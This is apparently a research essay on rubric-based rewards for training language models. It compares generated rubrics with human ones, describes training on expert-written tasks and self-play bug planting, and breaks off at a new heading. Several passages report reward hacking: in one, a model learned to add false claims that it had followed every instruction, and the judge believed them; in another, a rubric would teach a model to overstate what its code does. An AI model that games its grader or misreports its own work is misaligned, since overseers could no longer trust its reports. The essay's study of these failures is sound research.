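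Using more computing power to generate rubrics didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of generated rubrics per request from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's score slipped from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the model revise its rubric made no real difference either. Adding human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two of them, well above its score with generated rubrics, and 85.3% with eight.

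The judges' errors with generated rubrics came mainly from the rubrics rather than from how the judges used them, since people did badly with them too. Two people judged a random 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%, respectively, on the same pairs.

No model judge got much above 85%, even with a human rubric. Some of the remaining mistakes came from judges not following the rubric. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge marked one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. A laboratory that buys good rubrics still needs a judge that enforces their requirements.

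### What the generated criteria missed

One user asked for Java code "to convert sql query to mongo query to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for querying databases, but the MongoDB database uses a different one. The two languages differ too much for a short program to translate every query, so the human-written rubric required the answer to state this limit, specify which queries its code supports, and handle those correctly.

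The generated rubric kept "all the cases" as a requirement. It also required a particular software library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. One of the two answers was a partial converter falsely described as handling everything. The other said that full conversion was infeasible and offered a limited version. The human rubric favored this honest answer. The generated rubric favored the first one, so reinforcement learning with it would have taught the model to overstate what its code can do.

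Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it gave a higher score to an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on only 25% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics, against 91% with human rubrics. One prompt requested degrading sexual content about a real person. The generated rubric had criteria for whether the answer supplied the requested details, but none for whether it should have refused.

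In all three examples the request is faulty, and the generated rubric is written as if the request were sound. This is a narrower weakness than a general inability to recognize good work. Telling the generator to check first whether a request is possible, complete and acceptable might remove some of these errors, though Zhang and colleagues' trials of repeated revision give little reason for optimism.

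They also compared the criteria one by one. The best of five generation methods, which started from general criteria that people had chosen, recovered 54% of the human criteria. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. That looks even worse than Foody's guess, but the matching rule was strict. A criterion counted only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one, so a sound criterion that the annotators hadn't thought of counted as a miss.

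A second measure is more favorable to the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, from 1 to 5, and gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 18% of the model-written criteria and 10% of the human ones. By this measure, most generated criteria are at least relevant, and omissions do more harm than irrelevant criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found similar omissions in medicine, where a mid-sized model's rubrics captured the general intent of health questions but missed the detailed clinical criteria that people had included. The model's rubrics came closest to the human ones when it was shown human rubrics for similar questions.

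### How much the gap proves

Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs to be misleading. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if model judges reasoned badly about the pair, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Selecting pairs partly because models fail on them lowers the models' scores, and they did not look for pairs on which human rubrics fail. The gap of 22 to 28 points was therefore measured on hard cases and would probably be smaller on a typical sample.

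*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ordinary pairs from three standard collections. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. A human rubric therefore has much less room to help on these pairs, but a generated one can make the judge's decisions worse, apparently because the judge replaces a sound overall impression with a list of generic criteria.

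People also supplied both the rubrics and the correct verdicts in RubricBench. The annotators hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't fit their criteria to them, and the verdicts came from older datasets. Still, people may share preferences that aren't the only reasonable ones. Some users with a savings question would rather have an estimate that assumes a stated rate of 3% than a request for more information. A model that chose the estimate would be marked wrong.

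For training, the larger uncertainty is how far accuracy on such pairs matters. Suppose a judge compares two attempts and is right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are random. The correct direction then wins by a margin of 2*p* − 1. The number of comparisons needed to make that margin stand out from the noise is proportional to

4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (2*p* − 1)²

This comes to 24 at an accuracy of 60% and 1.04 at 85%. The weaker judge needs about 23 times as many comparisons, but eventually leads to the same result. Random mistakes make training slow and expensive, but they don't bias it.

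If a judge's mistakes follow a pattern, such as consistently preferring long and confident answers, more comparisons only strengthen the preference, and the model learns to write that way. RubricBench contains many pairs that test for this kind of mistake, so its results are a better guide to the risk of reward hacking than to the average value of a rubric in training.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

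Sun and colleagues repeated the test in June 2026 with GPT-5.4, which scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none. GPT-5.1 had scored 54.6%, but part of the rise may come from differences in procedure, since Gemini 3 Flash also scored 2 points higher in this version. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, still scored 83.1% with human rubrics, so the gap had narrowed only slightly after three months of new models. GPT-5.4 is now several releases old, and these figures don't show how the best models of December 2026 would do.

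A change of method made a much bigger difference. Sun and colleagues suspected that models write poor rubrics because they use general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that both answers in a close pair will meet. They had GPT-OSS-120B look at pairs of answers that people had already compared and name criteria that would distinguish the better answer from the worse one. They took the pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, and removed any that overlapped with the tests, which left about 36,600.

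This produced a bank of roughly 1,000 criteria, each with a weight reflecting how well it predicted the human choices. For each new request, a small network uses the words in the request to pick six criteria. Later rounds of training concentrated on the pairs the system still got wrong or got right by a small margin. With this bank, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below its score with human-written rubrics.

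When the system chose the same six criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%. A generated rubric may thus contain the right questions and still fail because it gives trivial ones as much weight as decisive ones.

HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench, so the bank may reflect the tastes of a particular group of annotators. The bank also stayed 9 points behind human rubrics on safety, where rare distinctions matter most. Even so, the result undercuts the claim that people have to write the rubric for each task, because people here only chose between finished answers. Choosing takes less effort than explaining the choice and can draw on tacit knowledge.

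### Methods that learn to write rubrics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had earlier used the same kind of information on a larger scale. They showed a model several answers to a request, ranked from best to worst, and asked it for "hard rules" that the request states outright and "principles" that explain the ranking. They then had the model judge the answers again with its rubric, and discarded the rubric if it led to the wrong choice. The rankings came from people, other models and programs.

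The researchers trained two copies of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, on the surviving rubrics. One copy was trained to write rubrics and the other to judge with them. The pair averaged 70.1% on ten measures of judging, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model doing both jobs and 61.7% for the best rival judge of similar size.

The two copies learned separately, so the first was not rewarded for writing rubrics that the second could use. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added that reward in a system called Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM first trains the judge with fixed rubrics, rewarding each verdict that agrees with the recorded preference. It then keeps the judge fixed and trains the rubric writer, rewarding it when the judge reaches the right verdict with its rubric. Training repeats these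 two steps. The average rose from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the rubric writer first gave only 72.4%, probably because an unskilled judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which rubrics are good.

Rubric-ARM also improved a model trained on its verdicts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed every instruction in 76.2% of IFEval prompts, up from 72.5%. Training with another judge, which uses no separate rubric, raised the score to 73.6%. Programs can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions, so these scores don't depend on a model's judgment.

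On RubricBench, however, Sun and colleagues measured Rubric-ARM at 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. A grader that fails on deliberately misleading pairs can therefore still be useful for training, at least on ordinary requests. This is the best available evidence that the RubricBench gap doesn't directly measure how much worse generated rubrics are for training. The trained model may still have learned bad behaviors that IFEval doesn't test.

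Meta's researchers started from expert rubrics instead of preferences. Their paper, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes both a test and a training method. People hired through Surge AI wrote all the prompts and rubrics for the test's 1,645 conversations. They kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Some prompts contain six or more instructions about tone, format or length, while others depend on instructions from much earlier in the conversation.

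The training method, RIFL, produces many rubrics from a smaller number written by experts. To do this, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics from several thousand expert examples. They measured its agreement with new expert rubrics by the F1 score, which combines the share of generated criteria that experts also wrote with the share of expert criteria that the model found. Training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

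The starting score of 0.64 is far above the 0.25 to 0.38 that Zhang and colleagues measured for generated rubrics. Both the matching rules and the requests differed. Models can turn an explicit list of instructions into criteria fairly easily, but they are much worse at supplying requirements that a user left unstated.

He and colleagues also trained a judge on about 19,000 prompts, using experts' decisions on whether answers met each criterion. Its agreement with experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini. The final reinforcement learning used human-written prompts, generated rubrics and the trained judge. Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. On two outside tests, its score rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge and hardly changed on IFEval. The smaller gains on outside tests suggest that some of the improvement was specific to the style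 of Surge AI's prompts and rubrics.

In early runs, the model learned to add claims to its answers that it had followed every instruction, and the judge treated these claims as true. He and his colleagues then added two criteria to every task, one against such self-praise and one against unfinished answers. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to a final score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for giving partial credit. The test itself requires answers to meet every criterion, which favors the stricter reward.

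RIFL supports dividing the work between experts and models more than it supports relying on either alone. Experts wrote thousands of example rubrics, and a model extended their work by writing rubrics for prompts that had none. But He and colleagues did not train a comparison model with expert rubrics for the same prompts, so their results don't show how much performance they lost by using generated ones.

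### The same model trained on both kinds of rubric

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice on the same prompts, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics written by o3-mini. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells human-made training data. They used two sets of prompts. One had 1,500 everyday prompts with about 10 human-written criteria each, and the other had 1,864 expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics with about 18 each.

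| Measure | Before training | Generated rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New everyday prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| New expert problems, rubric score | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
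| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures, which include two win rates not shown here. On new prompts of the same kinds, generated rubrics gave about 60% as much improvement as human-written ones. If that ratio held generally, generated rubrics would be better value whenever they cost much less and a laboratory had plenty of prompts.

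The advantage of human rubrics is also less secure than those first two rows suggest. The rubrics used to score new prompts were written under the same guidelines as the human training rubrics, so the model trained on human rubrics had already been trained on similar grading criteria. On the two tests with fixed answers, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, the two versions differed by less than a point. On AlpacaEval, a large difference in win rate disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests that the human rubrics partly taught the model to write more. The comparison also uses o3-mini, a model from early 2025, which becomes dated in a way that the experts' work doesn't.

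The best results came from adding generated criteria to human ones during training. At each step, o3-mini compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, listed differences that the human rubric didn't cover, and turned them into new criteria. For example, one chemistry rubric gave full marks to any answer that mentioned limewater turning milky as a test for carbon dioxide, whether or not the answer also included something irrelevant or usefully noted that the reaction is specific to that gas.

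With the extra criteria, the score on expert problems rose from 39.2 to 41.5, and on everyday prompts from 61.0 to 63.2. The gain on expert problems was about as large as the gain from switching from generated to human rubrics. A person who writes a rubric before training can't foresee every habit the model will develop, whereas a model can read thousands of new attempts during training. These runs always used the generated criteria alongside human ones, so they don't show how well generated criteria would work alone.

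Other training runs show that generated rubrics are useful, but not how they compare with human ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) used them to train three small models on 2,000 real user requests, and all three improved. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models with GRPO on generated medical rubrics and tested them on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by experts. Scores rose by 1.8 to 9.4 points, so the improvement carried over to criteria that the generator hadn't written. However, the answers of the two older models also became much longer.

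Experts can also write a reference answer instead of a rubric. In the health experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on generated rubrics did consistently better when the generator was given a reference answer. The answer can supply criteria that the generator would otherwise miss.

### Errors in human-made graders

All these comparisons use human work as the standard, but that work contains errors too. Even in RubricBench, human rubrics sometimes led to the wrong choice. One user wanted a polite email saying that he had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric stressed complete information, so it favored a long reply full of topics he hadn't mentioned. Sun and colleagues' bank of learned criteria chose the short reply, which people had preferred. Across the whole test, the bank alone was right on 152 pairs, and the human rubric alone was right on 155.

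Answer keys have worse problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 very hard questions written by academics and other specialists. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers found a lower rate of expert disagreement in their own review, about 18%, and have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions.

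The errors are partly due to how the makers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the expected answer, and a model will nearly always fail when the expected answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers, and models fail on all of those but on only 20% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. The same thing happens when a laboratory asks a supplier for tasks with very low pass rates, so it has to check graders more carefully when it requests harder tasks.

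The same selection affects tests of software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming tasks that human developers had screened for fairness. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59%). Most often the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in other cases they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. At least 16% of the full set is therefore flawed.

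Such flaws are understandable, because the original programmers wrote the tests to check their own repair and had no reason to allow for all the other correct ones. The tests are human-made, but nobody wrote them to grade a model. An expert writing a training task can avoid this mistake by trying the tests on several different solutions.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors.

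An error of this kind does more damage to training as the model becomes more skilled. A weak model fails the task anyway, so a wrong answer key changes little, but a strong model gets no credit for solving the problem, and a rare attempt that makes the same mistake as the expert gets a large positive weight. Expert answer keys for well-defined calculations therefore become less dependable as models approach the experts' level. When strong attempts repeatedly disagree with the key, it is sensible to recheck it.

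Physics calculations have one right answer, so it is possible to prove the expert wrong. Such proof is rarely available for open-ended work, where the models' own judgment is still markedly biased. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and operations. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task when the work was graded by hand. The models had trouble identifying the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

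Epoch AI set the tasks and decided what counted as good, much as people supplied both rubrics and verdicts in RubricBench. But the bias it describes matters for model judges, because a judge that favors its own style will reward attempts that resemble what it would have written. The same bias could distort a laboratory's buying decisions. If the laboratory asks its best model to choose between an expert's rubric and the model's own, the model may choose its own even when the expert's is better.

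## Training experiments on expert-written tasks

Companies that sell expert-written tasks have trained openly available models on their own products to test whether the models improve. One of the most fully described of these tests used CoreCraft, a customer-support simulation that Surge AI published in February 2026.

### A simulated computer-parts retailer

CoreCraft simulates a fictional online shop for computer parts. It holds more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including customers, orders, warranty terms, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. A model working as a support agent has 23 tools for actions such as searching orders and processing returns. Specialists designed the tasks, and annotators filled the shop with records. As in a real business, some timestamps conflict, some entries are incomplete, and long search results are cut off without warning.

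In one task, the agent has to check whether the parts of a customer's computer work together, recommend fixes and give the new total price. To do this well, the agent has to look up the order and the catalog, find that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, recommend another case and add up the prices again. GPT-5 mini then judges the final response against the expert's rubric, in which each criterion is a factual statement about what the response should contain. Mehta and colleagues quote a criterion for a similar fault, under which the response must identify that the power supply is too weak for the graphics card.

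The reward is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets six out of eight gets 0.75. The model attempts each task 16 times, using a separate copy of the shop each time, and GRPO compares the rewards. The pass rates below are stricter, because a response passes only if it meets every criterion.

Mehta and colleagues split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with about 357 billion parameters, for one pass through the training tasks. Its pass rate on the test tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, a difference of about 17 tasks. The test tasks use the same shop and tools as the training tasks, so they can't show whether what the model learned is useful elsewhere. Three outside tests give better evidence of that.

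| Outside test | What it asks for | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, parallel calls | Several correct tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Customer service for another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |

The Toolathlon result is the most impressive, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The trained model scored 25.0%, 26.9% and 25.0% in three tests. It solved 19 of the 108 tasks all three times, compared with 10 before training. Because all three tests used the same trained model, they show that its score is stable, but not that a second training run would produce the same gain.

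Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to diverse tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows, but they didn't vary any of these. They list a comparison with synthetic tasks and simplified rubrics as future work.

CoreCraft was also hard for the best models of early 2026. The top score on an enlarged set was 30.8%, from Claude Opus 4.6. When asked for all November orders of a product, GPT-5.2 got exactly ten results, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so a laboratory can't tell from these scores whether training on CoreCraft would still improve its current model.

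### Prompts with dozens of requirements

In ComplexConstraints, the model only has to write an answer, so the tasks need no simulated company. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes its training set of 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and other office work. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria. For example, one rule in a staffing task forbids assigning pork preparation to anyone with a religious dietary restriction, so the model has to work out which employees the rule covers.

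Experts wrote the prompts from scratch, along with a reference answer and a rubric for each, and a second expert reviewed each one. Before writing the rubric, the expert read several model answers and restated what the user wanted and why. Surge AI explains this step with the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename to find the file extensions. A rubric based on the literal request would reward an answer that fails on ".jpeg" and ".c". RubricBench found that models also took flawed requests at face value when they wrote rubrics.

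The author then tests each criterion on the model judge by grading an answer by hand and checking that the judge gives the same verdict. Next, the author edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration more precisely. Much of this procedure could be automated, given a reliable source of correct verdicts.

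The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a Qwen3 model roughly 60 times larger without this training. Its score rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations.

The largest gain was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, even though every training prompt was a single message. The score on that part of MultiChallenge rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one conversation, the user asked for answers of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, requested step-by-step instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote a five-sentence list, while the trained model kept to three sentences.

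MultiChallenge is better evidence of transfer than AdvancedIF. People hired through Surge AI wrote AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, although *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes it as an independent design with different rubric authors. The paper also compares its 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with RIFL's 6.7-point gain using generated rubrics, but calls the comparison only suggestive. The two projects trained very different models, and Qwen3-4B started from a much lower score.

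*Autorubric* (2026) provides a small check from outside the data industry. The study trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 320 AdvancedIF prompts with expert criteria. The model's average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but those same prompts were used to pick the best of ten saved versions, which inflates the result. Expert rubrics can therefore improve a model when outsiders use them too, but this trial doesn't test transfer to other kinds of prompt.

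### Credit for each criterion

CoreCraft and ComplexConstraints both give partial credit. This matters most on hard tasks, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. Suppose four attempts at a task meet 2, 5, 5 and 8 of its 10 criteria. Under pass-or-fail scoring, all four fail, so the model learns nothing from them. Under scoring by criterion, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so GRPO gives the attempts weights of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 and reinforces the one that met 8 criteria.

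With eight attempts per task, pass-or-fail scoring would waste 43% of groups at a pass rate of 10%, and 66% at 5%, because all eight attempts would fail. Partial credit can make many of these groups usable. A supplier can then sell harder tasks without requiring the buyer to run hundreds of attempts at each.

Surge AI did a training run on what it calls General Agent Tasks, which involve spreadsheets, calendars, web browsers and other office software. It reports that with pass-or-fail scoring, only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts, and that the share rose to 82.7% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

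*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), the later paper on the same run, shows that an attempt that met fewer than half the criteria still received a minimum reward for effort. It could earn up to 0.40 by making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. An attempt that met no criteria could therefore tie with one that met four out of ten. The 82.7% includes tasks that earned only this effort reward, so it overstates what scoring by criterion achieved. The model also learns nothing from a reward above zero if every attempt gets the same one.

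In the RIFL experiments, rewarding only answers that met every criterion gave a better final score than giving partial credit. This is probably because all-or-nothing scoring works once a model already passes fairly often, while partial credit helps a model that almost never passes.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model in the General Agent Tasks run, almost never succeeded. The researchers therefore trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts at the same 363 tasks by another open model, Kimi K2.6, before applying reinforcement learning. It went from passing 4 of 40 similar tasks (10.0%) to passing 11 (27.5%). It also gained 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the expert-written tasks from the effect of imitating Kimi. Toolathlon also isn't fully independent of the training tasks, since it inspired them and supplied some of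 their tools.

The more surprising gains were in software, which the training tasks didn't cover. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs and changes to real code, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The model also ran formal tests of its code in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a companion paper, suggests that training made the model more reliable at using knowledge it already had. It adds that the results don't yet show how to design tasks to produce particular effects.

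A second pass over the same tasks brought no improvement, and by the third the model was getting worse, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They suggest that more varied tasks may help more than repeated passes. This limits how much training a small hand-built set can support in practice, and generators are meant to provide a steady supply of new tasks.

### Coding tasks and professional work

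Surge AI's largest experiment is on coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), written by Surge AI researchers, used 1,700 tasks from the company's own expert-built collections. For 1,000 of these tasks, an expert wrote a new request for a change to a real code repository, with a reference solution and hidden tests of the requested behavior. Other tests, many from the repository itself, check that existing features still work. In the remaining 700 tasks, the model works at a command line, and expert-written programs inspect what it produces.

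The reward again gives partial credit, so passing 3 of 12 checks on the requested change earns 0.25. Breaking a single existing feature earns zero, even if all 12 checks pass. Without this rule, the model could earn credit for a new feature by breaking an old one.

The researchers used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, for about one pass. The intervals in the table show the range of gains that is consistent with the results, given the limited number of test tasks.

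| Test | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

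Three of the six intervals include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, which involves spending hours building complete systems, comes from only four tasks. The results are much more convincing when pooled, with a gain of 7.0 points and an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, counting the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once. Four of the tests appeared after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the task authors can't have copied them.

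These intervals account for chance differences among test tasks but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained the model only once.

The paper also compares attempts before and after training. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly all of what was asked, but it put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. The trained model put them in the right place and passed every test. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned to finish its work properly and gained little new knowledge of programming.

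If that is right, it weakens one argument for having experts write the tasks. Tasks that teach a model to finish its work need detailed requirements and reliable hidden tests, but they may not need rare professional knowledge. Generated tasks might teach the same habits if the generator can produce such requirements and tests.

Mercor, a rival supplier, got similar gains in professional work. Its paper *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training two models on 1,928 expert-written tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, improved from 16.1% to 27.3% on 480 new tasks of the same type. Much of the improvement remained when Mercor gave the models a different set of tools, and both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

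Mercor's preparations show that factors other than the tasks can easily change a score. Its PowerPoint tool, for example, returned an empty response even when it had worked. Fixing such faults and adjusting the agent's instructions raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7% to 28.7% without training, about as much as one pass of training would have added. Mercor also found that scores on its 480 tasks varied by 1 to 3 points between test runs. A gain of about 3 points from a single run, like the one on Terminal-Bench 2 in the General Agent Tasks experiment, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

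### The missing comparison

All five supplier experiments compare a trained model with the same model before training. None trains a second model on generated tasks, none repeats its main training run to see how much the result varies, and all come from companies that sell the kind of tasks they used. They show that training on between a few hundred and 2,000 expert-written tasks can improve a model's results on tests from other sources, but not that the improvement depended on experts. DeepSeek has also reported gains on outside tests after training on generated tasks.

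Mercor argues that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because its best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the 10 to 12 points are the combined effect of the tasks, the algorithm and the computing power. To measure the data's contribution, Mercor would have had to change only the data.

Some researchers have made narrower comparisons, mostly in medicine and by changing only the rubrics. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 health prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, using physicians' rubrics to score the answers. The model scored 34.8% after training with human-written rubrics, 32.0% with generated ones, and 35.9% with generated ones when the generator could see a reference answer. Scale AI sells human-labeled data, so the near tie between the best two runs against its commercial interest.

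Two later medical studies also suggest that experts can contribute without writing a rubric for every task. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric on the same 7,034 questions. Rubrics that physicians had edited worked better than a model's first drafts. Rubrics that a model generated from general principles distilled from the physicians' work did as well as the edited ones, and sometimes slightly better. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with reusable criteria, chosen from a pool to suit each question, beat training with automatically generated rubrics and came close to training with physicians' rubrics for each question.

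*Agent-R²* (2026) compared 1,000 office tasks that came with real files to 1,000 matched tasks with files written by a model, training one version of a model on demonstrations of each set. The version trained with real files scored 43.3% on GDPval, a test of professional work, and the other scored 41.4%. The difference is small, and the experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning. It also tests the value of real files more than the value of expert authors, because the same automated process produced both sets of tasks.

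Surge AI could make the full comparison inside CoreCraft. A model would write 1,000 tasks and rubrics for the same shop, filtered so that their pass rates match those of the expert-written set. Researchers would train GLM 4.6 several times on each set and compare the results on outside tests. They would also need to repeat the comparison with equal budgets. If an expert-written task costs 50 times as much as a generated one, the money for 1,000 expert-written tasks buys 50,000 generated ones, but running them all with the same number of attempts per task takes about 50 times as much computing. Generated tasks could give worse results when the number of tasks is equal and better results when the data budgets are equal, or worse results again once the budget includes computing.

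## Training experiments on generated software tasks

Experiments on software tasks come closest to comparing human-made tasks with generated ones, a comparison missing from the suppliers' experiments. Public repositories hold a huge number of working programs, and a computer can check a result by running the code. A generator can also create a task by deliberately breaking a working program. The original version then proves that a repair exists, even if every attempt at the task fails.

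Earlier systems used this idea to build fixed collections. SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. BugPilot had coding agents add features and kept the cases in which they accidentally broke something, since such bugs look more natural. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) objected that these systems don't adapt their tasks to the model being trained as it improves. In their alternative, Self-Play SWE-RL, a single model learns from both planting bugs and repairing them.

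### How one model plants and repairs a bug

The model starts with a bare repository, which contains the source code and the other software the code needs to run. Nobody tells it which tests exist or how to run them. It has to explore the code, choose some test files, find a command that runs them, and write a short program that turns the output into a list of passes and failures.

The model then damages the code. In one version of the instructions, it must delete whole files or large pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. In another, it must search the project's history for old fixes and undo some of them. In both versions, the model also deletes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the damage, which imitates a bug that a project's own tests did not catch.

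A program accepts the bug only if it meets these conditions, among others:

- The chosen test files existed in the original repository, and enough of their tests pass on the undamaged code.
- The damage affects a minimum number of code files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail.
- Weakening the tests hides at least some of the failures.
- Every damaged file matters. The program restores the files one at a time, and each restoration has to make at least one failing test pass.

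The same model then tries to repair the bug. It gets the damaged code without the project's history, where it could have looked up the original. It also sees the test changes that would undo the weakening, and it has to make the code pass the restored tests. In one example, the restored line checks that a forecasting program can start from the results of an earlier run. Before grading, a program puts the original test files back, so the model gains nothing by tampering with them. An attempt scores +1 if all the relevant tests pass and −1 otherwise. Some failed attempts become new tasks, with the half-repaired code as the starting point.

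The reward for planting a bug depends on *s*, the share of the repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight:

| Result | Reward for planting the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug fails a validity check | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds, or all do | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8*s* |

The reward is 0.78 for a bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts and 0.10 for a bug that it repairs in four of eight. The expected reward is highest at a pass rate of roughly 20 to 25%, well below the 50% at which pass-or-fail scores vary most, so this reward favors harder tasks.

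Tuning the difficulty this way made little difference, since results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally. They suspect that the model can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. The instructions for creating bugs mattered more. A model that was simply asked to introduce bugs made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and training on these bugs gave the worst results. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with undone fixes worked best.

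### The comparison with human-written issues

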